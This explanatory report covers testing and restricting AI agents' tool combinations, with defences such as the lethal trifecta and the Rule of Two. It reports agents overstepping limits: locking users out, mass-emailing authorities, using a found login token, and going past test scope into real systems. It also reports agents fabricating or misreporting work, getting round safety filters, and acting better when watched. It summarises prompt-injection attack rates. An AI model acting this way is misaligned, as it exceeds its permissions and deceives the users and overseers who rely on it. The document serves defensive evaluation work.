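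Additions can also affect how safely an agent behaves. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave five models reusable skills that made them better at harmless tasks and tested them on three benchmarks. With the skills, the agents carried out more unsafe actions when a user made a harmful request. Even expert-selected skills had this effect, and it grew as the skills improved through feedback on harmless tasks, so a team that measured only success on ordinary work would have missed it.

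### Measuring harm from combined skills

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, directly tested whether harmless skills become harmful together. They wrote 150 cases, each with a skill that only finds things and a skill that acts on them. Nine models tried every case five times with neither skill, with each one alone, and with both. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent, working in a simulated environment, changed the thing that the finding skill had identified, not if it merely described a harmful action.

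No model did any harm with neither skill or with the finding skill alone. The other results were:

| Model | Acting skill alone | Both skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
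| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% |

The average interaction is 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0 = 32.2 percentage points. All nine models had the same skills and therefore the same reach, so the range from 0% to 91.5% comes entirely from differences in how the models behaved, which nobody could have predicted by reading the skills.

Xie and colleagues split the risk of a path, meaning a sequence of skills, into two factors:

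r = a × q,

where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability of harm if it does. If the tools cannot produce the harm at all, q is zero. Otherwise both factors depend on the model and the situation. When the researchers explicitly told the models to use both skills, the average rose only to 35.9%. So the models that did harm had mostly combined the skills without instructions to do so. The Claude models and GPT-5.4 stayed below 5%, which suggests that they were not simply failing to notice the connection.

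Another experiment gave five models 401 opportunities each to install something harmful. On average, they did so 1.1% of the time, but 83.9% of the time when a separate review skill had first endorsed the installation. The review skill cannot install anything, but its output made the models less careful. A model that resists one kind of combination may still be vulnerable to another. In the previous experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in only 0.7% of trials even when told to use both skills, but in this one the endorsement raised its harmful installations from 0 to 401 out of 401.

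A third experiment asked ten models to approve or reject risky requests in 118 cases. They approved 15.7% when the context was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was related, and 34.0% when it included advice from another skill that gave no formal permission. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 had lower approval rates with related context than with unrelated context, by 2.4 and 1.6 points, but differences that small could be chance.

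These results are evidence that testing skills separately can miss serious problems. The percentages do not estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because Xie and colleagues built each case around a possible harm, and a real collection of tools may contain few paths to harm.

Small risks could still add up across many paths. If N paths each have a risk r and are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Twenty tools have 380 ordered pairs, so if each pair had a risk of 0.1%, that chance would be 32%. Xie and colleagues offer the formula only as an approximation, since real failures are not independent. Most pairs, such as a calculator followed by a calendar, probably carry no risk, so the true chance could be far lower.

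### Tools and wording together

An agent's behavior can depend on the combination of its tools and instructions. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, gives an example. Testers put the model in simulated situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. When it had access to a command line and the system prompt included words like "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

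In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented pharmaceutical company, with a system prompt that told it to act boldly in service of its values. It found evidence that executives planned to falsify clinical trial results, and emailed a summary to regulators and a news organisation before the user could intervene. Anthropic says such whistleblowing is perhaps appropriate in principle, but warns that it could go wrong if the model has incomplete or misleading information.

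Without a tool that could send anything, the model could only have protested to the user. The wording of the prompt seems to have affected how readily it used the tools it had, and Anthropic saw similar but less extreme actions with subtler prompts. The card does not give rates for each combination of tools and wording, so readers can't calculate the size of the interaction from it.

The card reports that in 414 automated test conversations, Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for in 58, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 could easily be chance, though Anthropic says the Opus 4 cases were often more extreme.

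Later cards show that careful wording does not always restrain an agent. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic gave the model control of a screen and set it tasks that were secretly impossible. The model often found a workaround that the user had not approved. For example, when asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. Unlike earlier models, it used such workarounds even when the system prompt discouraged them.

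In coding tests, Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor about destructive actions. A team that had tested it only with coding tools might have expected an improvement everywhere. But a small pilot found kinds of misuse with screen-control tools that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, and Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training is probably less effective when a model controls a screen.

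Wording does help in other situations. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in both short and long conversations, the model handled harmful requests better with the system prompt from Anthropic's website than with no system prompt. Anthropic reported a similar benefit for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. When Anthropic monitored that model's use inside the company, it also caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, but in fewer than 0.01% of the replies monitored.

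Sometimes the prompt is wrong about the tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but were actually online and gained access to other organisations' real systems. In another case, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Neither account reports what the models would have done under every other combination of settings, so neither shows which setting mattered most.

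### Testing only with every tool on

A team might hope to avoid all these combinations by evaluating the agent once, with every tool on. If the agent is safe with everything, the argument goes, it must be safe with less. For reach, this is correct. Any sequence of calls that an agent can make with a smaller set, it can also make with a larger one. If capability set A is part of capability set B, then

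reach(A) ⊆ reach(B),

where ⊆ means that everything in reach(A) is also in reach(B). *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves a similar result for skills. If every arrangement of the combined capabilities is safe, then each skill is safe by itself, but the reverse does not hold.

The proof assumes that adding a tool never disables another, but in real software it can. Microsoft found name clashes involving 775 tools, and 32 servers each had a tool called "search". OpenAI's kit for building agents stops with an error if two tools have the same name, while Claude Code avoids the problem by adding a prefix to each name. OpenAI also limited developers to 128 tools at the time, so an agent with more than that could not have run the all-on test.

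The team also has to work out the limit on an agent's reach by analysing its tools, not just by watching it run. Even if an agent with 20 tools leaks nothing in 1,000 runs, a leak may still be possible. To rule it out, the team has to show that no sequence of calls could send private data to the wrong person. That may be feasible for an agent that can only read a calendar and set reminders. But an agent with a command line and internet access can do so many things that the analysis will rule out very little.

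Removing a tool limits what an agent can do, but it can also make the agent more likely to do harm, because the agent may do something worse with the tools it still has.

An agent that lacks a tool may misuse another one to get the same job done, as seems to have happened during Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a login token on the computer and used the command line to post a question in a public channel from its user's account. With a search tool on, it would presumably have searched instead, even though the command line would still have been available. This is a single anecdote, with no matching run in which the search tool was on, but it shows how a test with every tool on could miss a problem.

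An all-on test can also underestimate what an agent can do. Suppose a model chooses the right tool 90% of the time from a long list and 94.7% of the time from a short one, the same gain that GPT-5.4 showed on TRACER's main benchmark. If a dangerous task takes 20 correct choices in a row, and each choice is independent, the chance of success is about 12% with the long list (0.9^20) and about 34% with the short one (0.947^20). An evaluator who used only the long list might conclude that the model was nearly incapable of the task. Real agents can often recover from a wrong choice, so the difference may be smaller.

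The all-on test is still worth running, especially if many customers switch everything on, but it covers only that one set of capabilities. For any other set that customers use, the team needs either a separate test or a good reason to expect similar behaviour.

### Settings beyond the tool flags

Tool flags are only some of the settings that affect an agent. A team with four on/off tool flags, three model versions, two system prompts, memory on or off, and three permission modes (which set when the agent must ask before acting) has 16 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 576 possible configurations.

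A team that upgrades its model cannot assume that earlier results for its tools still apply, even if every tool flag stays the same. Even a small version change can alter the effect of a combination. In the installation experiment, the rate of harmful installations after an endorsement was 100% for Opus 4.5 and 25% for Opus 4.6. New versions can also arrive quickly, as Anthropic's three versions in five months show. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, version 5.1 followed in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November.

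Two versions of a system prompt can differ by a single sentence, such as Claude Code's length limit, so a system prompt has far more than two possible values. Memory has even more, because it depends on what the agent has already done. According to Xie and colleagues, two skills may be unconnected in one task and connected in another, depending on the request, the session's memory and the results so far. A test that starts with an empty memory will miss any interaction that depends on something the agent saved earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation of its own assessment, that some misconduct may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than the company expects.

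It is even harder to know which tools an agent has when other companies run the tool servers. One flag may connect an agent to every tool on a server. Most servers in the Microsoft survey had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256. A server can change its list of tools at any time, and only 226 of the 1,470 declared that they might. An agent can therefore gain a new tool after passing its tests, even if nobody on the team has changed a flag. If the team saves the full tool list and descriptions with every test result, it can at least see when a result no longer matches the agent it is running.

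## What it costs to evaluate an agent's tool combinations

The main AI developers run their safety tests with a few sets of tools, but customers can switch on many other combinations. Testing every combination of 20 tool flags would take about 315 million runs for a single task. Covering every pair of flags would take 2,400 runs, but in many of them the agent will have no reason to use the tools together.

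### Which tools developers switch on

For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports security tests in four kinds of environment: coding, tool use, screen control and web browsing. The model had the standard Claude Code toolset in a test of harmful coding requests, and screen and command-line control tools in a test of harmful computer tasks. The browser tests ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. Anthropic mostly tests alignment, including behaviour such as lying or escaping restrictions, in a variety of setups rather than in particular products.

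OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with workplace applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. An appendix covers "dots", which are agents that run continuously. Each has its own cloud computer, a browser and any tools the user connects. OpenAI's earlier *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with research tools, a visual browser, a command line with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive.

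These are sensible choices because many customers use similar sets. But OpenAI sorts its workplace results by type of harm and Anthropic sorts its security results by environment, so readers can't tell whether an agent with email behaves differently once it also has a browser. Connectors make this problem worse, since an administrator who can switch 20 of them on or off separately can choose from about a million sets.

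OpenAI did run one test with a tool missing, in which it gave models tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether they disclosed this in their final answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, didn't disclose it in 77.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A test with every tool on would not have revealed the older model's problem.

Safeguards can interact too. Anthropic has a filter that sends requests suspected of cyber misuse to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test of prompt injection, an attacker hid instructions in material the agent would read. The filter sent 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to the older model, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The cyber safeguard therefore seems to have increased the risk from prompt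 injection. However, the filter did not choose requests at random, and the two models did about equally well on a different set of attacks. Anthropic had left this filter out of earlier versions of the test.

### How many agents have published tests

Most companies that sell agents publish far less than Anthropic and OpenAI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025.

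| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Publishes no internal safety results | 25 |
| Has no public information on outside testing | 23 |
| Accepts outside tools through MCP | 20 |

Of the agents studied, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own safety reports. Even if all four accept MCP tools, at least 16 other agents accept tools made by other companies and have no such report. Some developers may test more than they publish. The researchers did no testing themselves, and they received substantive comments on only four agents when they asked companies to check the entries.

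The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes lead author Leon Staufer as saying that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying language model. Nearly all the agents use a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so one thorough evaluation of a model can inform many products, but it leaves out the tools, memory and instructions that each product adds. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which teams had significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed them to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability.

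It is also unclear who should test an agent that a customer assembles. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

### The cost for 20 tools

A team that wants to test combinations has to decide how many capability sets to try and how many times to repeat each one. Twenty on/off tool flags allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 sets. The standard pairwise array covers every combination of settings for any two flags with 8 sets. For any three flags, the coin-tossing argument gives an upper bound of 69 sets, and the doubling construction reduces this to 18.

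Each set needs repeats because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose it fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)^n.

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A team that sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/n.

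Suppose each run reads 200,000 tokens, counting the context again at every step, and writes 5,000. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read by Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million written, so a run costs $1.60 + $0.20 = $1.80.

| Plan | Capability sets | Runs per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 8 | 2,400 | $4,320 |
| Every triple, doubling construction | 18 | 5,400 | $9,720 |
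| Every triple, coin-tossing bound | 69 | 20,700 | $37,260 |
| Every capability set | 1,048,576 | about 315 million | about $566 million |

A developer could reduce these costs by caching the repeated context or using a cheaper model. If each run takes ten minutes and a thousand agents work at once, the pairwise plan takes less than half an hour, but the full plan takes about six years.

Large developers already run tests on the scale of the pairwise plan. Anthropic reports a coding test with 200 attacks on each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts for a single setup. Repeating it with all eight sets of tools would take 64,000.

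The 3/n rule also helps in reading published results that report no failures:

| Test | Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: dots receive 500 emails each, a third of them hostile | 100 | 3% |
| OpenAI: dots receive misleading hints | 151 | 2% |
| Anthropic: attacks on a browser agent with its strongest safeguards | 1,100 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI: an automated attacker keeps rewriting an email | 2,638 | 0.1% |

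The last two limits are probably too low, because the runs were not independent. Anthropic's 1,100 attempts came from 110 scenarios, and OpenAI's 2,638 came from 100 attack chains, in which each email was a revision of the one before. If each scenario or chain counts as one run, both limits rise to about 3%. OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

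### What the run counts leave out

An agent may not use two tools together just because both are turned on. In the eight-set array, a typical set has about 11 tools on, but a task that needs three of them exercises only three of the 190 possible pairs. If an agent uses a particular pair in 5% of runs, then about 15 of 300 runs will use it. Even if none of those 15 fails, the failure rate for runs that use the pair could be as high as 18%.

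A more realistic plan is to write a separate task for each pair of tools that gives the agent good reason to use both. At 300 runs per task, the 190 pairs would take 57,000 runs and cost about $103,000. All 1,140 triples would take 342,000 runs and cost about $616,000. A large developer could afford either, but a small company building its first agent probably could not. Somebody also has to write the tasks and a way to recognise a bad result in each.

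Another tool in the set can mask a pair's failure if it offers a safer way to do the job. For instance, a search tool might have prevented Claude Opus 4.6 from using a login token to post a question in a public channel. In any eight-set array built by the standard recipe for 20 tools, some pairs are on together in only one set, so those pairs are tested with only one selection of other tools. The recipe also uses 300 runs to test an agent with no tools. Swapping "on" and "off" in every column replaces that empty set with the full one, but then some pairs are on together only when all 20 tools are on.

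Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, there is a 97% chance that 300 runs will include no failures. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is no higher than that takes about 30,000 runs per set with no failures, or 240,000 for the pairwise plan. That much testing would be excessive for an agent that suggests restaurants, but an agent that handles a million payments a day would make about a hundred mistakes a day if it failed once in 10,000 payments.

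Testing one task per run can also miss failures that build up over a long session. OpenAI tested whether dots stayed within their permissions when other tasks came between the first and the last. Testers found moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and in 19.7% with ten, but no severe ones.

Tool combinations tested with one model need to be tested again with the next. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its system cards, includes two October 2026 updates involving GPT-6 Luna alone. A developer that repeated the 57,000-run plan for every version would need about 270,000 runs a year at Anthropic's pace of three Fable versions in five months.

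OpenAI's results include an example of an effect that changed between models. OpenAI tested instructions telling the agent when to ask for the user's approval, and measured how often agents caused harm in difficult workplace tasks:

| | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

By the formula for I, the interaction between the new model and the instructions is 3.0 − 3.4 − 8.0 + 18.8 = 10.4 percentage points. Part of this was unavoidable, because Astra's rate was only 3.4% without the instructions and could not fall by 10.8 points as Sol's did. But the instructions cut Sol's rate by more than half and Astra's by only about an eighth, so Sol's result would have been a poor guide to how much they would help Astra.

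### Combinatorial testing of AI systems

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech began applying combinatorial methods to machine learning before agents were common. They mostly looked at combinations of conditions in data. For example, a collection of road pictures might include some taken in snow and some taken at night, but none taken in snow at night.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed a measure of such gaps and illustrated it with the problem of predicting how a model trained on one data set will perform on another. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used combinatorial coverage to choose test images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, and showed that it can select test sets that are hard for a model. NIST (2024)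 has a continuing project in this field, with recent papers on autonomous systems and the life cycle of machine-learning products.

The same methods can combine changes to a model's input, such as blurring a picture and darkening it. According to *TestifAI* (2026), the challenge is predicting what a model will do when many such changes occur together.

For tools, the simplest prediction extends the formula for I. If A, B and C have no three-way interaction on the additive scale, the failure rate with all three on is

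f(ABC) = f(AB) + f(AC) + f(BC) − f(A) − f(B) − f(C) + f(none).

In the earlier example, an agent can cause a leak to someone whose address the user has not supplied only if it has all three tools (files, contacts and messages). All seven terms on the right of the formula are therefore zero, so it wrongly predicts no leaks for an agent with all three. Pairwise results can help a team decide where to look next, but they cannot rule out failures that need three tools.

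Coverage measures for agents are still fairly basic. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents whose behaviour varies, defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the agent calls at least once during the tests. If an agent has ten tools and calls three, its tool coverage is 0.30. According to the paper, a trivial call counts as much as thorough use. An agent could call each tool in a separate run and score 1.00 without ever using two together.

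Pair coverage would be easy to calculate from logs by counting the different pairs of tools the agent uses in the same run and dividing by the number of possible pairs. With 20 tools, an agent that used three in one run and three others in the next would have covered 6 of the 190 pairs, or about 3%, while its tool coverage would be 30%. This measure would reveal much of the gap between turning tools on and using them.

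Using a generator to build the array can also waste runs. *SeqTG* (2026) tested two common generators, PICT and Jenny, on 100 random configurations. Covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. If a generator produced 20 capability sets and the team ran each 300 times, about 2,400 of the 6,000 runs would go towards covering that last 10%. The eight-set array for 20 unrestricted flags avoids this problem, but a team whose tools have complicated rules may need a generator. That team could save money by running the sets that cover the most pairs first and stopping early, as long as it checks that the remaining pairs are harmless.

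These studies do not show how many agent failures a covering array of tools would find. The evidence on small combinations comes from ordinary software, and an agent's failures may follow a different pattern.

### Choosing sets by use or severity

A covering array treats every pair as equally important, though customers may use some sets constantly and others never. Suppose three capability sets account for 80%, 15% and 4% of an agent's use. Testing them takes 900 runs per task. If none of the runs fails, and the 1% limit holds for all three, the failure rate across all use of the agent on that task is at most

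0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%,

even if the agent fails every time with every other set. No covering array offers a guarantee like this, because it may not include the sets that people use.

OpenAI takes a similar approach by replaying real work. It simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Such tasks already involve realistic combinations of tools, so nobody has to invent the combinations. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its engineers may use Codex differently from its customers.

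Choosing tool sets only by how often customers use them can miss serious faults. JHipster's developers tested 12 popular configurations and found none of the six faults. A failure in a rare set can also do far more damage than one in a common set. If 0.1% of customers give an agent access to both medical records and outgoing email, a leak there could be worse than thousands of badly formatted calendar entries. The team can allow for this by multiplying each set's share of use by the estimated harm of a failure, and giving more runs to the sets with the highest scores. These estimates are uncertain, but they are usually better than assuming that a failure in any set would be equally harmful.

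The tool combinations that agents use most may often be the ones that can do the most harm. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an independent assessment of 100 agents. The assessment found that nearly all had the conditions for one hostile document to take them over, and that the most dangerous combination was the default: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A team with little money should probably test the default combination first, then those that can move money or private data.

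### What automated evaluation changes

Agents can now write tasks, simulate a workplace and judge the results, so large tests need much less human labour. In the hostile email test, OpenAI's attack program, GPT-Red, wrote 166 emails for each of 100 runs. For another test, OpenAI used an automated process to create the tasks, work environments and misleading notifications.

If runs are cheap, a team can screen many sets quickly before testing a few thoroughly. Ten runs have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure if the true rate is 30%. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, pairs of harmless skills led to harm in 33.6% of trials on average, so ten runs would usually be enough to detect an interaction that large. Screening one task for each of 190 pairs, at ten runs each, would take 1,900 runs and cost about $3,400. The team could then spend its remaining money on pairs that failed or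 that could do serious harm. Ten runs would miss most failures that occur in only 1% of runs, so this works only as a first pass.

An automated attacker can also search for failures instead of repeating the same test and waiting for one to occur. The result then depends heavily on how good the attacker is. Gray Swan, a security company, trained two versions of an attack program on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports these success rates for attacks on models without extra protection against prompt injection:

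| | First attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but less safe against the stronger one. The filter that sends requests to an older model affects both comparisons, but a low failure rate against one attacker is still weak evidence of how a model would do against a better one. The attack programs had practised on these scenarios, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

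Repeats still matter with automated attacks. In a similar test of screen control, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, one in each of two scenarios. If Anthropic had made 10 attempts per scenario instead of 200, it would have had about a 10% chance of seeing either success.

Judging the results is harder to automate. In two of OpenAI's tests, the only run flagged as misbehaviour at one setting turned out to be a false alarm when a person checked it. If an automated judge wrongly flagged 1% of good runs, a 57,000-run evaluation would produce about 570 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person more than a week of full-time work. Harmful runs that the judge misses are a worse problem, because nobody has a reason to look at them. More runs also do not help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use, a limitation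 OpenAI lists for its own results.

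## Restricting which tools an agent may hold together

A team that cannot test a million capability sets can rule out most of them. It can forbid combinations known to be dangerous, or offer customers only a few sets that it has tested. For example, a customer-service agent might have up to three tools: Records reads customers' files, Web returns stored copies of web pages, and Email sends messages to any address. These tools make eight possible sets, and the number allowed depends on the approach.

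### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- an ability to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal data.

The model reads its instructions and the material it is working on in the same context, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a web page contains an order to look up ten customers and email their details to a stranger, an agent with the Web, Records and Email tools may obey it. Without Web the agent cannot read the page, without Records it cannot look up the customers, and without Email it cannot send their details. Removing any one of the tools therefore blocks this attack, however badly the model behaves.

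Filters meant to recognise hostile text give no such guarantee. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a test of 12 published defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Attackers who could adapt their methods beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

Newer defences do better. In August 2026, Willison reported on a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions in place of the user. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models. But the attacks came from 72 scenarios, and if each scenario counts as one run, the attacks' true success rate could be about 4%.

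The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete customer records doesn't need the agent to be able to send them anywhere.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers deletion too. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
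- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting again with an empty context must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives examples of agents that keep two properties and restrict the other:

| Agent | Keeps | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms bookings, and the agent cannot visit web addresses it has made up |
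| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits data only from trusted authors |

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's original diagram, which labelled every overlap of two properties "Safe". Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C) can do harm without any private data. Meta's researchers changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that B covers access to any system that matters, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore change things only where the damage would be minor. This answers the objection, but developers must still decide which systems matter.

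Human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through, one permission request was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, which would have blocked 89% of these commands, but the testers' refusal rate is low enough to matter even if the study understates it.

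### Separation of duty

Long before agents existed, banks and armies had a similar rule called separation of duty, under which no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive task. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives the example of purchase orders. A person who can both create and approve orders can approve a phony one and pocket the money. If two people hold those permissions separately, they would have to conspire to commit the same fraud.

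Computer systems often enforce this through roles, each of which carries certain permissions. Ferraiolo et al. (2001) define two kinds of rule in a proposed US standard. Under a static rule, nobody may hold n or more roles from a given group. Under a dynamic rule, a person may hold them all but may not activate n or more in one session. The Rule of Two is a dynamic rule with n = 3, applied to properties instead of roles.

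Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that a user can get around a dynamic rule by performing one step, ending the session, and performing the next step in a new one. An agent could do the same if one session saved a summary of customer records to a shared file and a later session with Web and Email opened it. Starting the later session with an empty context does not help if the agent can still read the private data from a file or its memory.

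A static rule closes the loophole, but Simon and Zurko consider it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. An agent that may never hold both Records and Email cannot both look up a customer's order and email the delivery date.

A compromise is to decide by what has already happened. Crampton (2003) describes the Chinese Wall model, which controls access to documents that could create a conflict of interest, and which a system can enforce by recording who has opened what. For the customer-service agent, such a rule could be:

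```
if session.hasUsed("Records") and session.hasUsed("Web"):
    disable("Email")
```

The agent can start with all three tools and loses Email only once it has read both private data and outside text. Meta allows a similar one-way switch, in which an agent browses the web and then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The lost tool must stay off for the rest of the session, because hostile text may still be in the context. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of step "narrow", meaning that the agent continues with a smaller capability set and all later checks use that set. However, an agent may lose a tool halfway through a job that needs it.

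*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules that allow, deny or audit the use of one tool after a given other tool. Such a rule could let an agent send email before it reads records but not afterwards. Each rule covers only two tools, so it cannot express the trifecta exactly. To block the theft, a team might have to forbid Email after Records even in sessions where the agent has read nothing from outside.

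### What a ban costs in an office

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) designs a system for an invented company with 15 tool permissions. An agent gets a permission only if its department may have it, the task seems to need it, and no rule forbids the resulting combination. For example, an agent may not hold permission to read the database together with permission to send external email or make web requests. If the first two checks would allow both, the system removes the permission to communicate externally.

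Noyan acknowledges that this would disrupt ordinary work, because companies often send data from a database to their own internal web services. A more precise rule would allow web requests only to internal addresses. The department limits also needed correction. In 600 tasks written by a language model, Noyan found 46 cases in which a department lacked a permission the task required. Widening some limits and clarifying the company's policy reduced the number to 3.

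A company can find such problems before they stop anyone's work by running the system in an observe-only mode, which logs each tool call it would have denied but lets the call go through. Noyan has not yet measured how well the whole design works.

Bans alone also leave far too many sets of tools to test. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, of which five read private data, five read untrusted content, five send data out and five do none of these. A set contains the trifecta if it has at least one tool of each of the first three kinds, which is true of 31 × 31 × 31 × 32 = 953,312 sets. Banning these removes 91% of the 1,048,576 possible sets but leaves 95,264.

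### Evaluated bundles

A team can go further and replace the 20 separate flags with, say, five profiles, each a fixed list of tools. Testing each profile 300 times takes 1,500 runs per task, fewer than the 2,400 in the pairwise plan. If no run fails, every tool set in use probably has a failure rate below 1% on that task.

The guarantee lasts only while the profiles stay fixed, so the team has to fully retest any profile that gains a tool. Retesting one profile takes another 300 runs per task, and retesting all five takes 1,500.

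Some products already offer fixed restrictions. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison describes, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but does not stop hostile text from reaching the model. OpenAI's head of security said it reduces functionality and is not meant for everyone. sds-mode's *The Rule of Two*, the documentation for an agent tool, shows a worker for internal code with five tools for reading, searching and editing files, and no web access or command line. Both products restrict what an agent can do, but neither description includes test results for each remaining set of tools, which an evaluated bundle would need.

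The main objection to fixed profiles is that they make agents less useful. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* argues that people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and act on it, and that pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained. Sophos is a security vendor and gives no figures, but the complaint is plausible and resembles Simon and Zurko's objection to static rules. Administrators who want one more tool for one department will ask for exceptions. If those exceptions turn five profiles into 50, testing them takes 15,000 runs per task.

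### Joint rollout and logging

Tests before release will miss some failures, so a team should also release access gradually. If two tools were rolled out separately, very few users would have both. A joint rollout gives the combination to 1% of users, and the team expands access only if that combination works well. Good results from the same tools in other combinations do not justify expanding access.

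This limits how many people a bad combination can reach, but it doesn't guarantee in advance that a combination is safe. It also makes the team wait longer before releasing each new set.

To trace a failure to a combination, the team needs a record of the full capability set for every session, along with the other settings that affect the agent:

```
profile:  web-mail, version 3
tools on: Web, Email
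model:    version 5.2
prompt:   version 12
changes:  none
```

The last line matters if a rule can remove tools during a session. Without it, the team might blame Email for something that happened after Email was off.

These records show which set is failing, but not whether its tools interact, unless some sessions had each tool alone.

### Which of the eight sets each approach permits

Suppose the team has tested three profiles for the customer-service agent and is releasing two of them gradually. The last column shows each profile's share of users.

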